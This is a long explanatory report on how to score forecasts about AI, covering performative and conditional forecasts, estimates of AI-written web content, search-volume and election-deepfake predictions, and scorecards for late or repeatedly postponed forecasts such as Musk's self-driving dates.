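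The remedy is to condition on the danger as well as the law, which gives the right answer in each row of this example. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could do this on a large scale. Combining ten yes-or-no factors takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate forecasts, far too many to ask of a person but manageable for AI. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method would fail if the forecaster left out a factor that affects both the law and the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

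Judges can't check a causal forecast against history because events happen only once, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can play on from the same point many times to see the range of outcomes. They can also reload a saved game, change one decision and measure its effect. This lets them compare how much accuracy AI forecasters lose across ordinary, conditional and causal questions. Alexander thinks the loss could well be similar in the real world, though the real world is harder to forecast overall. One difference from the real world is that the game's players don't read the forecasts.

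### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Governments and companies do read forecasts, and a warning may lead them to prevent the harm. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, define a correct forecast in a way that allows for this:

F = P(Y | do(F))

A published forecast is correct if it matches the probability of the event after people have reacted to the forecast.

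Suppose a serious AI-assisted cyberattack has a 60% chance of happening if nobody gives a warning, and every 10 points of risk in a published forecast lead to precautions that remove 5 points of real risk. A forecaster who publishes 60% cuts the real risk to 30%, so the forecast is too high, while one who publishes 40% cuts it to 40% and is correct.

Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues imagine a government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%, in a world where distancing always works. If the forecaster says 90%, the government acts and there is no outbreak. If the forecaster says 10%, the government does nothing and there is an outbreak. Every other forecast is also wrong, because any number above 50% prevents the outbreak and any other number allows it.

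A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, meaning that publishing it helps make it true. If investors believe a forecast that powerful AI will arrive by 2027 and pay for the chips it needs, the AI may well arrive sooner than it otherwise would. A judge who checked only the date would score the forecast as fully correct, even though it would have been less accurate if everyone had ignored it.

The delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules shows how a warning can become impossible to check. Businesses and several governments said the rules would be unworkable without technical standards, and lawmakers gave the missing standards as a main reason for the delay. Nobody will find out whether applying the rules in August 2026 would have caused the trouble they predicted.

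In the Covid example, the forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting a large outbreak if the government does nothing and none if it orders distancing. Both forecasts are correct whatever the government does. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response it specifies, and if nothing else drives both the response and the outcome. If frightened people stay at home before the government decides anything, "if the government does nothing" no longer describes the situation the forecaster had in mind. Some Covid forecasters took a simpler approach and predicted only a short time ahead, before new policies could make much difference.

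### Rewarding forecasters whose forecasts matter

Conditional forecasts ensure that a correct answer exists, but they create a new scoring problem. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier research. In a version about AI policy, a government must choose between two programmes to prevent AI-enabled fraud. Programme A has a 50% chance of success and programme B has a 25% chance. The government asks a forecaster for both probabilities and picks the programme with the higher forecast.

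- If the forecaster is honest, the government picks A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25.
- If the forecaster says 20% for A and 25% for B, the government picks B. The forecast for B is correct, and the expected score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.19.

Lying about A improves the forecaster's score, because nobody ever tries A, but it also halves the chance that the government's programme succeeds. The forecaster has steered the government towards the outcome that is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that if decisions can respond to forecasts in any way, no ordinary scoring rule always rewards correct forecasts, even when forecasters condition on the decision.

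One of two proposed remedies is to reward forecasters mainly for how well the decision turns out. Suppose the forecaster gets 1 point if the chosen programme succeeds. An honest forecast that leads the government to choose programme A earns 0.5 points on average, while a lie that leads it to choose programme B earns 0.25. But a forecast of 90% for A and 10% for B would also earn 0.5, because the government would still choose A, so the judge adds a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be too small to make up for the points lost by steering the government to a worse programme, so the judge needs to know roughly how much the programmes' chances of success differ.

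The other remedy is to remove the part of the expected Brier score that reflects only the event's uncertainty, *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the true probability. The liar gained only because that part is smaller for programme B (0.19) than for A (0.25). If the judge scores only the squared gap between the forecast and *q*, the honest forecaster and the liar both get zero, so lying gives no advantage. To catch the lie, someone would still have to try programme A at least some of the time.

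Judges have to estimate *q* from results, which takes at least two cases of each option that someone tries. That could work for a rule that dozens of cities adopt, but not for a single decision such as the US chip controls. For one-off policies, a judge can still ask what the forecaster stood to gain from the decision. Amodei runs a company that competes with Chinese developers, and he published his forecast to keep the controls in place. The forecast could still be right, but his stake in the decision is a reason to want it in a form that someone else can score.

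People who warn about AI should give at least two probabilities and say what would count as a response to the warning. For example, a researcher might say in 2026 that there is a 30% chance of a serious AI-caused accident by the end of 2029 if governments don't require safety tests, and a 10% chance if they do.

- If governments require the tests and no accident happens, the 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01. The 30% gets no score, so the researcher can't claim that the tests prevented an accident, and critics can't call the warning a false alarm.
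- If governments do nothing and no accident happens, the 30% gets a score of 0.09. The quiet years then favour someone who had said 1% by 0.99 ÷ 0.70, or 1.4 to 1.
- If governments require the tests but companies ignore them, the verdict depends on what the researcher counted as a response, so the wording has to settle this in advance.

If a researcher gives only a single figure, such as 30%, the judge has to guess whether it already allows for people responding to the forecast. Forecasters who later say their warning worked should have to show that someone acted on it and that places where nobody acted fared worse.

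## How should forecasts about AI and public information be scored?

Three well-known forecasts about AI and public information have reached their dates. The first, that up to 90% of online content might be AI-made by 2026, was wrong for text. The second, that search-engine volume would fall 25% by 2026, can't be settled with public data. The third was that deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video of real people doing or saying things they never did) would disrupt the 2024 elections. It was wrong, but that is weak evidence about later elections.

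The forecasts concern effects that move at different speeds:

| What changes | How fast | Records from before 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume: how much content AI makes | Months | Archived webpages, but little for video or social media |
| Traffic: visits to publishers and reference sites | A few years | Each site's own logs, mostly private |
| Belief: what people accept as true and whom they trust | Many years | Long-running surveys |

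### Where the 90% came from

Europol, the EU's police agency, stated in *Facing reality?* (2022) that experts thought as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. Its only source for this claim was a 2020 book by Nina Schick, who writes about AI and advises companies on it. But according to her speaker biography, Riva Media's *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, the book gave the date as 2030. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*, Schick called the number a "punchy stat" and credited it to unnamed experts, who meant only audiovisual content by the end of the decade. Europol's date was four years earlier, and its claim covered all online content.

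In November 2022 Schick told a public relations conference that 2026 was a more accurate date than 2030, Communicate magazine (2022) reports. Two months later she said the share might reach 90% by 2025, according to MacDailyNews' *90% of online content could be generated by Generative AI by 2025* (2023). Victor Riparbelli, who runs Synthesia, an AI video company that Schick advises, had predicted 95% by 2025. None of them explained how to count "content", which could mean pages, videos, hours watched or new posts.

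### How much of the web AI writes

Researchers have since measured AI-generated text online in several ways. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages for the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, looked only at articles. The highest estimate comes from a 2025 study by the marketing company Ahrefs, cited in *DeGenTWeb* (2026).

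| Study | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026, mostly written by AI | 50% |
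| Ahrefs | New pages in 2025 with any AI text | 74% |

Europol's forecast is therefore wrong for the web's text as a whole. The share could come near 90% this year only under the loosest definition, which counts any newly published page containing some AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI's share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the two years before. Even at the faster pace, it would take another eight years to reach 90%.

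The forecast's score also depends on how its wording is interpreted. The percentile scores used earlier for dates give a penalty of 33 points against a result of 24% if "as much as 90%" was a median, but 6.6 if it was a 90th percentile. A more careful forecaster who put the 90th percentile at 40% would have received a penalty of 1.6.

Old pages make up much of the web, so AI's share of all pages lags behind its share of new ones. Suppose AI wrote 20% of a web that replaces a tenth of its pages each year, and half of the new pages are AI-made. After a year, AI's share is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23%. If its share of new pages stayed at 50%, its share of all pages could never pass 50%. *Dream machine* (2026) repeats a newer version of the forecast, 90% to 99% by 2030. Graphite finds that AI's share of new articles has been flat at about 50% since early 2025, which counts against that forecast.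 But articles are only one kind of page, and the growth of AI's share of the whole web is still speeding up.

News outlets drew opposite conclusions from the same figures in an earlier version of Graphite's study, published in 2025. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) took them as evidence against a flood of AI text, while the Greek newspaper To Vima concluded that Europol's forecast "may not be far off".

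Counting pages also overstates how much AI text people read. Visokay and colleagues estimated AI's share at 11.6% among the web's most central sites, measured by links from other important sites, and 27.5% among the least central. To Vima reports that Graphite found people wrote 86% of the articles that rank highly on Google.

None of these studies counted images, audio or video, where Schick's experts had expected the change. Their 2030 forecast is still open, and nobody can score it without a measure of video.

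### Detectors and the missing baseline

Bestvater and colleagues and Visokay and colleagues both ran a detector called Open Pangram on samples of English pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. One team got 10% and the other 33%.

A detector makes two kinds of error, flagging human text and missing AI text. If a judge knows how often it makes each, the true share is:

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

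Visokay and colleagues measured the detector's false alarms on pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022, when AI text was rare. They had set the detector to flag 1% of human text in tests, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the old bilingual ones. If it now flags 30% of bilingual pages and catches 72.5% of AI text, its rate on fully AI-written English, then the true share of AI-written bilingual pages is (0.30 − 0.285) ÷ (0.725 − 0.285), or about 3%. A judge who used the raw 30% would overstate the share by about ten times.

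Correcting with the same formula closes only a little of the gap between the two studies. With 1% false alarms, which is about what Bestvater and colleagues found for 2021, their 10% becomes about 13%. For the true share to be 33%, their detector would have had to miss about seven in ten AI pages. The two teams probably differed in how they classified pages that a person wrote and AI edited. A forecast about "AI-generated text" therefore needs to name the detector, its settings and the correction. Otherwise, it could be resolved with a figure that is off by a factor of three.

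AI text is harder to detect in other languages. The detector caught only 36% of it in the non-English test set, and the researchers had no test texts for the languages of more than half the non-English pages in the sample.

Old web pages are a usable baseline only because Common Crawl has been saving them since 2008. Nobody kept a comparable public sample of social media feeds or private messages. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* says in its method notes that Common Crawl probably underrepresents sites with paywalls or logins. Platforms hold the missing data and often restrict it. The EU fined X, formerly Twitter, partly for not giving access to data, according to EDMO (2026), a European network of fact-checkers and researchers.

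### Did search volume fall by 25%?

In February 2024 Gartner, a research firm, predicted that traditional search-engine volume would drop 25% by 2026 as people turned to chatbots. Journalists soon restated the prediction in different terms. MediaPost's *Traditional Search Forecast To Fall 25% By 2026* extends the forecast to traffic to publishers' sites. TheWrap's *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* replaces "volume" with "traffic" and calls the prediction aggressive because Microsoft's Bing had gained little share from its chatbot.

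Search volume and traffic from search can move in opposite directions, because search engines now answer many questions on the results page. If searches rise by 10% but the share that ends in a click falls from 40% to 30%, visits from search fall by 17.5%. Gartner's forecast would then be clearly wrong if scored on volume, but most of the way to correct if scored on traffic.

The forecast also lacks a baseline. If search would otherwise have grown by 10% a year, a 25% loss against that trend would leave volume in 2026 only 9% below its 2024 level. "By 2026" could mean the start of the year or the end. Scoring the forecast also depends on counts held by the search companies. Google said in 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, but its previous official figure, at least 2 trillion, dated from 2016, so these figures can't show how search volume changed after February 2024.

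The forecast therefore can't be settled from public figures, although Google could probably settle its own part quickly. Traffic to reference sites is easier to track. Riparbelli (2025), in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, cites an 8% fall in Wikipedia's traffic over a year and blames social video and AI search. That is evidence of a change in the predicted direction, but it covers only one site and measures visits, not searches.

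### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was making it worse. Many countries held elections later that year, and researchers measured how much AI had contributed to misinformation.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide, collected by the magazine *Wired*. They worked out what each was for and what it would have cost to make something similar without AI. Schneier's *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* quotes their findings that half of the uses were not deceptive and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight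 First Amendment Institute, also notes that they had predicted there would be no AI misinformation apocalypse.

Other counts agree:

- The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during the 2024 European elections, VICE reports.
- The News Literacy Project, an American education group, collected more than 1,000 examples of misinformation about the US presidential race. Only 6% involved AI, according to Gizmodo.
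- The two biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, did not depend on AI, as Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told PolitiFact.

The best-known US deepfake was a robocall in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice. Its maker said it took 20 minutes and $1 to produce. The political consultant who ordered it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Nobody repeated it on that scale.

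Some researchers changed their minds before the vote. In late 2023, Michael Osborne, who co-wrote the 47% estimate of jobs at risk, criticised people who played down the danger. By April 2024 he was saying that AI's addition to misinformation was like a snowball in the ocean, according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet*.

These counts include only fakes that someone noticed, and a successful one might go unnoticed. They also don't measure how many votes the content moved. The Turing Institute argued that the effect was small because most of the people who saw the material already agreed with it. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist who tracks deepfakes, told PolitiFact that they had stirred up partisan hostility and helped entrench misleading impressions of candidates. Counting fakes can't rule out either effect. Warnings may also have led platforms and officials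 to act.

The original fear also lacked a rule for deciding whether it had come true. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election, partly because of hidden use of digital technology and AI in the campaign. The main concern was a coordinated campaign on TikTok, not deepfakes. The question "Will a court annul an election partly because of AI?" would have resolved Yes, but "Will a deepfake change an election result?" would probably have resolved No.

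### The 2026 midterms

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). This implies that they spent less than about $62,000 then. Groups affiliated with the Republicans produced 90% of the ads. Many of the ads showed opponents beside divisive Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

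The counts come largely from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. In early October, Franz and Ridout (2026) reported the project's total in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Ten days later, Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reported 220 ads. Some of the increase may be ads that were already running but that the researchers had not yet found.

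*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the videos did not disclose that they used AI. These videos did not necessarily break a rule, because only some states require disclosure. The true share of undisclosed videos is probably higher, because trackers tend to miss undisclosed ads that look real. If trackers missed 100 such ads, the share would be at least 79%.

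The verdict on the 2024 elections was right for that year. Extending it to later elections would be premature falsification, because there was too little AI advertising in 2024 to test the fear well. AI fakes have also improved far more than many experts had expected, according to *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* by Lyu (2026), a computer scientist who studies them.

But the 2026 figures don't show that the fear was justified either. Spending is a poor proxy for deception, as the $1 robocall shows, and an obviously artificial attack ad may deceive nobody. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, even a huge increase in AI content will change few minds, because people already had plenty of misinformation to choose from. Researchers could test this by showing randomly chosen voters either an AI-made attack ad or an ordinary one with the same message, then comparing what they believe a few weeks later.

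### Trust, the slowest effect

In the 2021 interview, Schick's larger worry was that people would stop believing real recordings. A politician filmed taking a bribe could call the video fake. Wiblin objected that photo-editing software had not caused chaos and that people might learn to rely on trusted sources.

Surveys of trust have a baseline from before 2022, but trust was already falling. The polling company Gallup has asked Americans about the news media since the 1970s, when about 70% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in them. By 2022 only about a third did. If trust falls by another ten points by 2036, AI will be one possible cause among many, including party politics and the decline of local papers. Fear of AI could also be a cause. The Daily Beast cites emerging research suggesting that alarm about deepfakes itself lowers people's faith in elections.

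### What to start measuring now

The most useful measurement to begin now would be a yearly record of what a random sample of people see online, including social media and video. Participants would agree to let researchers save this material, so the platforms' permission would not be needed. Researchers could then settle forecasts about AI's share of what people see and count how many visits go to publishers, search engines and chatbots.

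The same people could also take a short test each year. Researchers would show them a mix of authentic and AI-made clips and record how often they disbelieve the authentic ones, the effect Schick feared. With 2,000 people, a yes-or-no survey question has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so a five-point change over ten years would show up. To find out whether AI caused the change, researchers could give a randomly chosen part of the panel a tool that hides AI-made content and see whether their answers change less. That would still miss any effect that reaches everyone, such as politicians denying real footage.

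The researchers should save the pages and clips as well as the detector's verdicts, so that a better detector in 2036 can recheck the 2026 material. They would also need to collect new samples of human writing, produced under observation, every year. Pages from before 2022 can be used to measure how often a detector wrongly flags the way people wrote then, but people who read AI text every day may come to write more like it.

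## How should a scorecard treat forecasts that come true late or keep being postponed?

A scorecard should count a missed date as a miss even if the event comes later, and enter each new date as a new forecast. This lets a judge score someone who always puts the event a year or two away.

### A decade of "this year"

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, has forecast self-driving cars since 2013. The table lists seven of his forecasts whose dates have passed.

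| Date of forecast | What Tesla would have | Due |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | About December 2017 |
| February 2019 | Cars that find you in a car park and drive you to your destination unaided | End of 2019 |
| July 2020 | The basic functions needed to drive anywhere without a person | End of 2020 |
| January 2021 | Cars that drive more reliably than people | End of 2021 |
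| April 2022 | Driving ability that matches or exceeds people's | End of 2022 |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy | End of 2023 |
| April 2025 | In many US cities, cars that you can sleep in until you arrive | End of 2025 |

All seven were wrong. Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat, and ran the first cars without one in January 2026. By November 2026 it had driverless cars in parts of eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. Musk can fairly claim he was right that driverless Teslas would come, but not about when.

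His forecasts did not improve as he learned more. In October 2014 he predicted that by 2023 a car would let you sleep until you arrived. Driverless rides began in one city about two years after that date, so his nine-year forecast was about two years late. In February 2019 he allowed ten months, said he was certain, and was six years late.

Musk gave no probabilities for these forecasts, but suppose he was 80% sure each time. Each miss then has a Brier score of 0.64 (lower is better). At those odds, the chance of missing all six forecasts from 2019 onwards was 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000, compared with 53% for someone who had said 10% each time. We can multiply the probabilities even though the forecasts are related, because Musk made each one after the previous one had failed and could take that failure into account.

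A later success improves this record only a little. If a seventh forecast at 80% had come true, the average Brier score across all seven would be 0.55. The person who kept saying 10% would average 0.12, despite being badly wrong the last time.

A forecaster can keep postponing a predicted date without being evasive. Fast, the invented forecaster who gives an event the same 16% chance every year, will always say it is probably about four years away. The judge can score each of these dated forecasts without deciding whether the forecaster was honest.

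A fair record also includes the forecasts that came true on time. Musk gave 22 June 2025 as the tentative date for the Austin launch, and Tesla launched that day. In January 2026 he said that production of the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, would start in April, and it did, though very slowly. These dates were only weeks or months away when he gave them, and mostly under Tesla's control.

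### How existing scorecards handle late and open forecasts

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months, which its writers grade a year later. State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded forecasts so far. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent forecasts by well-known people. MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions* (2026) is a careful tally by a self-described satirical website. A forum post from mid-2026 grades eight claims from *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

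| Scorecard | Event comes late | Date not yet reached | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | Miss | Open, with some exceptions | 33 hits, 13 partials, 23 misses |
| AI Forecast Ledger | Miss | "On track" or "pending", outside the hit rate | 1 hit, 4 misses, 6 open |
| MuskOmeter | Half credit | "Pending", outside the hit rate | 8 on time, 14 late, 5 partial, 46 failed, 21 pending |
| *Situational Awareness* post | No such case yet | "On track", "open" or too early to grade | 3 on track, 1 wrong, 2 open, 2 too early |

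The State of AI Report is right to be strict about dates. In 2018 it forecast that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year, and in 2019 it graded that forecast a miss. Chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022, but the report defends the grade on the ground that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast".

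State of AI Report has been less strict about forecasts that were still open. One from 2025 was that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 midterm elections. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded that one "partial" before the elections took place. The forecast should have been marked "open" and graded after the vote.

The *Situational Awareness* post states in advance what would change a verdict. Aschenbrenner had expected open-source models to fade. The post marks this wrong because they were only three to six months behind the best proprietary models. The verdict would return to "open" if the gap grew to more than about 18 months for two consecutive generations of models. Readers can therefore check whether the grader applies the same rule later. The post's "on track" label is less useful, because it gives the forecaster credit for something that has not happened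 and has no effect on the score if it never does.

Judges also mark forecasts wrong too early. Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to reach about $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In March 2026 a reviewer called this his clearest miss, because the best estimate was $60 billion. By July, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion and OpenAI's was more than $40 billion, according to Financial Times figures in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). If his figure covered the industry rather than one company, his forecast was almost exactly right.

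A similar mistake appears in *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post that graded dozens of forecasts. It marked as false a forecast that a new line of research would produce a small model about as good as GPT-4. The forecaster pointed out in a comment that he had given this a 75% chance of happening before 1 February 2026, which had not yet arrived.

Only a forecast that something *won't* happen by a date can fail early. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits ten forecasts for 2026 five months before they were due. One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Because that forecast could already have failed, it was reasonable to check it early. The blogger at first thought it had failed, but found the case more ambiguous on a closer look.

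The Ledger avoids most of these errors by leaving open forecasts out of its hit rate. But that rate, 20%, covers only five forecasts, all with deadlines in 2025 or earlier, chosen because they were among the loudest. It is weak evidence about the slower forecasts on the Ledger's list, such as Yann LeCun's prediction that human-level AI is a decade away.

### What half credit measures

The State of AI Report grades a forecast as a partial if it got the direction right but failed a condition, for example because the event was smaller than forecast or a different company brought it about. Its success rate is 48% (33 of 69) if only hits count and 57% if partials get half credit. The choice matters much more for the ten forecasts made in 2025, where two hits, five partials and three misses give either 20% or 45%.

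Giving half credit for partial hits is not a proper scoring rule, because it can reward forecasters for reporting a probability they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks her prediction has a 20% chance of being a hit, a 50% chance of being a partial and a 30% chance of being a miss. If the judge counts a partial as half an event and applies the Brier score, she can expect the best score by reporting 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 45%. Readers would take that as the chance that her prediction comes true, which she puts at 20%.

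Half credit for lateness also lets a forecaster who is sure that something will happen eventually name any date, however early, and still expect at least half a point. On MuskOmeter, a forecast that came true late earns half a point and one that has not come true earns none. Any of the 46 forecasts now counted as failures can still earn half a point, however many years pass, while no late success can lose its half point. MuskOmeter puts Musk's accuracy at 24%, but only 8 of the 73 forecasts it has settled (11%) came true on time.

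Partial grades show that 13 of the State of AI Report's 69 forecasts were near misses, and the report found that its misses had more to do with timing than direction. A judge can show this without half points by grading direction, size and date separately or by reporting the length of the delay. MuskOmeter reports that Musk's late successes took about twice as long as he promised, a pace ratio of 0.5. That average leaves out the forecasts that have not come true, so his typical delay is longer.

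### A procedure for scoring slow forecasts

The following steps combine the best practices of these scorecards with the scoring rules from earlier sections.

1. **Fix the wording.** Write down what would count as the event and who will decide, before anyone knows the outcome. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) took this to mean Anthropic's own code, the most charitable reading, and still doubted that it had come true after seven months. A judge also has to grade what the forecaster said. The Ledger's rule for Geoffrey Hinton's forecast asks whether the number of radiologists fell, but the words it quotes are that deep learning would "do better than radiologists".

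2. **Split the forecast into direction, size and date.** Predictions Observatory's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* describes how researchers took 65 published expert predictions about AI and law and found 141 separate claims in them. None had a probability or a firm deadline, and many were so vague that they could hardly be wrong.

3. **Write down a distribution over dates.** Three or four probabilities are enough, such as the chance that the event happens by 2028, by 2032 and by 2040, and the chance that it never does.

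4. **Name the early indicators, and the date when silence starts to count.** Silence could start to count when the forecast's survival probability falls to 20%, for example. Any later explanation for a delay should pass Lakatos's test by predicting something new.

5. **Score the settled and open parts by valid rules.** Use the Brier score or log score for settled questions, and the censored log score or the cut-off CRPS for open ones.

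6. **Compare forecasts that look about equally far ahead, and include a simple baseline.** "No change" and "the trend continues" are the usual ones.

7. **Publish the open forecasts.** List each one with its probability and its next scoring date. When a forecaster gives a new date, add it as a new line and leave the old one in place.

The State of AI Report shows why a baseline needs probabilities. Someone betting against all 69 of its forecasts would have been right 36 times, or 52%, if partly correct forecasts count as failures. Its writers reply that most of their forecasts are of unlikely events, so betting against them all would be safe but uninformative. Whether their record is good depends on how sure they were. Suppose a typical outsider would have given each forecast a 20% chance, for an average Brier score of 0.33. If the writers were 48% sure of each, they would have scored 0.25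 and beaten the outsider. If they were 90% sure, they would have scored 0.43 and done worse than the outsider.

Their forecasts for 2027 would also benefit from the first step. One of the nine reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

### Driverless Teslas everywhere by the end of 2027

On 3 December 2026, Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that Tesla's driverless systems would work "everywhere on Earth next year". *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that this was his personal forecast, not company guidance. The forecast is easier to score than his earlier ones because it has a probability and a date.

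The wording is still a problem, because "work" could mean that the software can drive anywhere or that customers can use it anywhere. Customer use also requires permission, and each country sets its own rules for driverless cars. Tesla's supervised software is approved in nine EU countries, but a person must watch the road. The judge should ask Musk which he meant. A claim about ability could be tested by running cars with safety drivers in 30 randomly chosen cities around the world and counting how often the drivers had to step in.

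Suppose he meant that people can use it. The judge can then split the forecast into three questions about where Tesla will carry passengers with nobody supervising by 31 December 2027:

- in at least 20 US metropolitan areas (it now does so in eight);
- in at least one other country (it now does so in none);
- in at least 30 countries on six continents, a generous reading of "everywhere".

Anyone who is 99% sure of "everywhere" must be at least 99% sure of the two easier claims. If Tesla reaches 25 American cities and Canada but goes no further, Musk's Brier scores are at most 0.0001 on each of the first two questions and 0.98 on the third. Readers would see that he was right about the direction but wrong about the size, and no judge would have to decide how much credit to give a partly correct forecast.

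He gave a single probability for the whole year, so we can't tell how he spread it over the months. If he thought the event was equally likely to happen on any day of 2027, the chance that it wouldn't have happened by the end of September was 26%. If he thought that each month it hadn't yet happened, it had the same chance of happening, that figure was only 3%. So unless he gives a probability for an earlier date, the judge should wait until 31 December. Until then, the most useful indicator is approvals for driverless cars outside the United States.

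The judge could use Musk's own record as a baseline. A simple rule from Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, so seven misses in seven attempts give the next forecast a 1 in 9 chance, or 11%. Someone who said 11% would get a Brier score of 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.79 if it does. The judge could also use the trend in Tesla's driverless areas, which grew from one to eight between January and November 2026. If Tesla kept adding areas at the same rate, it would have about 18 by the end of 2027. If the number kept multiplying at the same rate, it would be well over 100, which would easily satisfy the question about 20 areas but would still not be everywhere on Earth.

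The list of open forecasts should also include two older ones due at the end of 2026. In January Musk expected driverless Teslas in a quarter to half of the United States by then, and in April 2025 he predicted millions of fully autonomous Teslas in the second half of 2026. In early December, Texas had registered 1,958 Teslas for driverless use. Both forecasts will almost certainly fail, but the judge should still mark them open until 31 December.

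### Why forecasters have little reason to be right in 2040

A company's head can benefit from a confident date long before anyone can check it. Ehsan notes that expectations of self-driving support much of Tesla's $1.68 trillion market value. The penalty for missing the date can be small. Tesla investors sued in 2023 over Musk's statements about self-driving, but a judge dismissed the case in 2024 after accepting that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism.

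Tournament forecasters have the opposite problem, because their rewards arrive late. Someone who discounts future money by 5% a year values a $100 prize in 2050 at about $31 today, and at less if the organiser might no longer exist by then.

An organiser can pay forecasters in yearly instalments and still reward honest forecasts. The log score for an open forecast splits into one part per year, which scores the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening that year if it had not happened already. Fast loses about 0.17 points for each year without the event, and Slow, the forecaster with a median of 20 years, loses about 0.03. After five such years the losses add up to 0.87 and 0.17, the same totals as before. Forecasters get the best expected score for each year by giving their true probability for that year, so even those who care less about later payments do best by being honest.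 The organiser has to hold them to the curve they gave at the start, because if they could revise it every January, the payments would test only one-year forecasts.

Prizes for the top few places give forecasters a different reason to distort their forecasts, especially when few questions have settled. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions and 30 other players. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities finished in the top three 13.5% of the time if she reported them honestly. She could raise that to 17.3% by distorting two of them, because an unusual forecast that comes true stands out. With about ten questions or more, distorting a single forecast gained her much less. A tournament on slow effects may settle only a handful of questions in its first decade, so organisers should pay by score, not by rank.

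Forecasters can also protect their averages by avoiding hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. Many questions about AI's long-run effects fall in that range. Requiring everyone to answer the same fixed list of questions prevents forecasters from skipping them.

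People also leave during a long tournament. Suppose 50 skilled forecasters have an average score of 0.10 and 50 weak ones average 0.30, so the whole group averages 0.20. If 40 of the weak ones leave, the average of those who remain is 0.13, even though nobody has improved. The judge should keep scoring the forecasts of people who left, since a dated forecast can be scored without its author.

Researchers have also tried to reward forecasters for being right early. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Individual foresight* that the usual score averages a person's errors from the day of their first forecast, so people can improve their score by waiting until the answer is clearer. Filling in the missing days with the group's average only partly fixes this, because the group's forecasts also improve over time.

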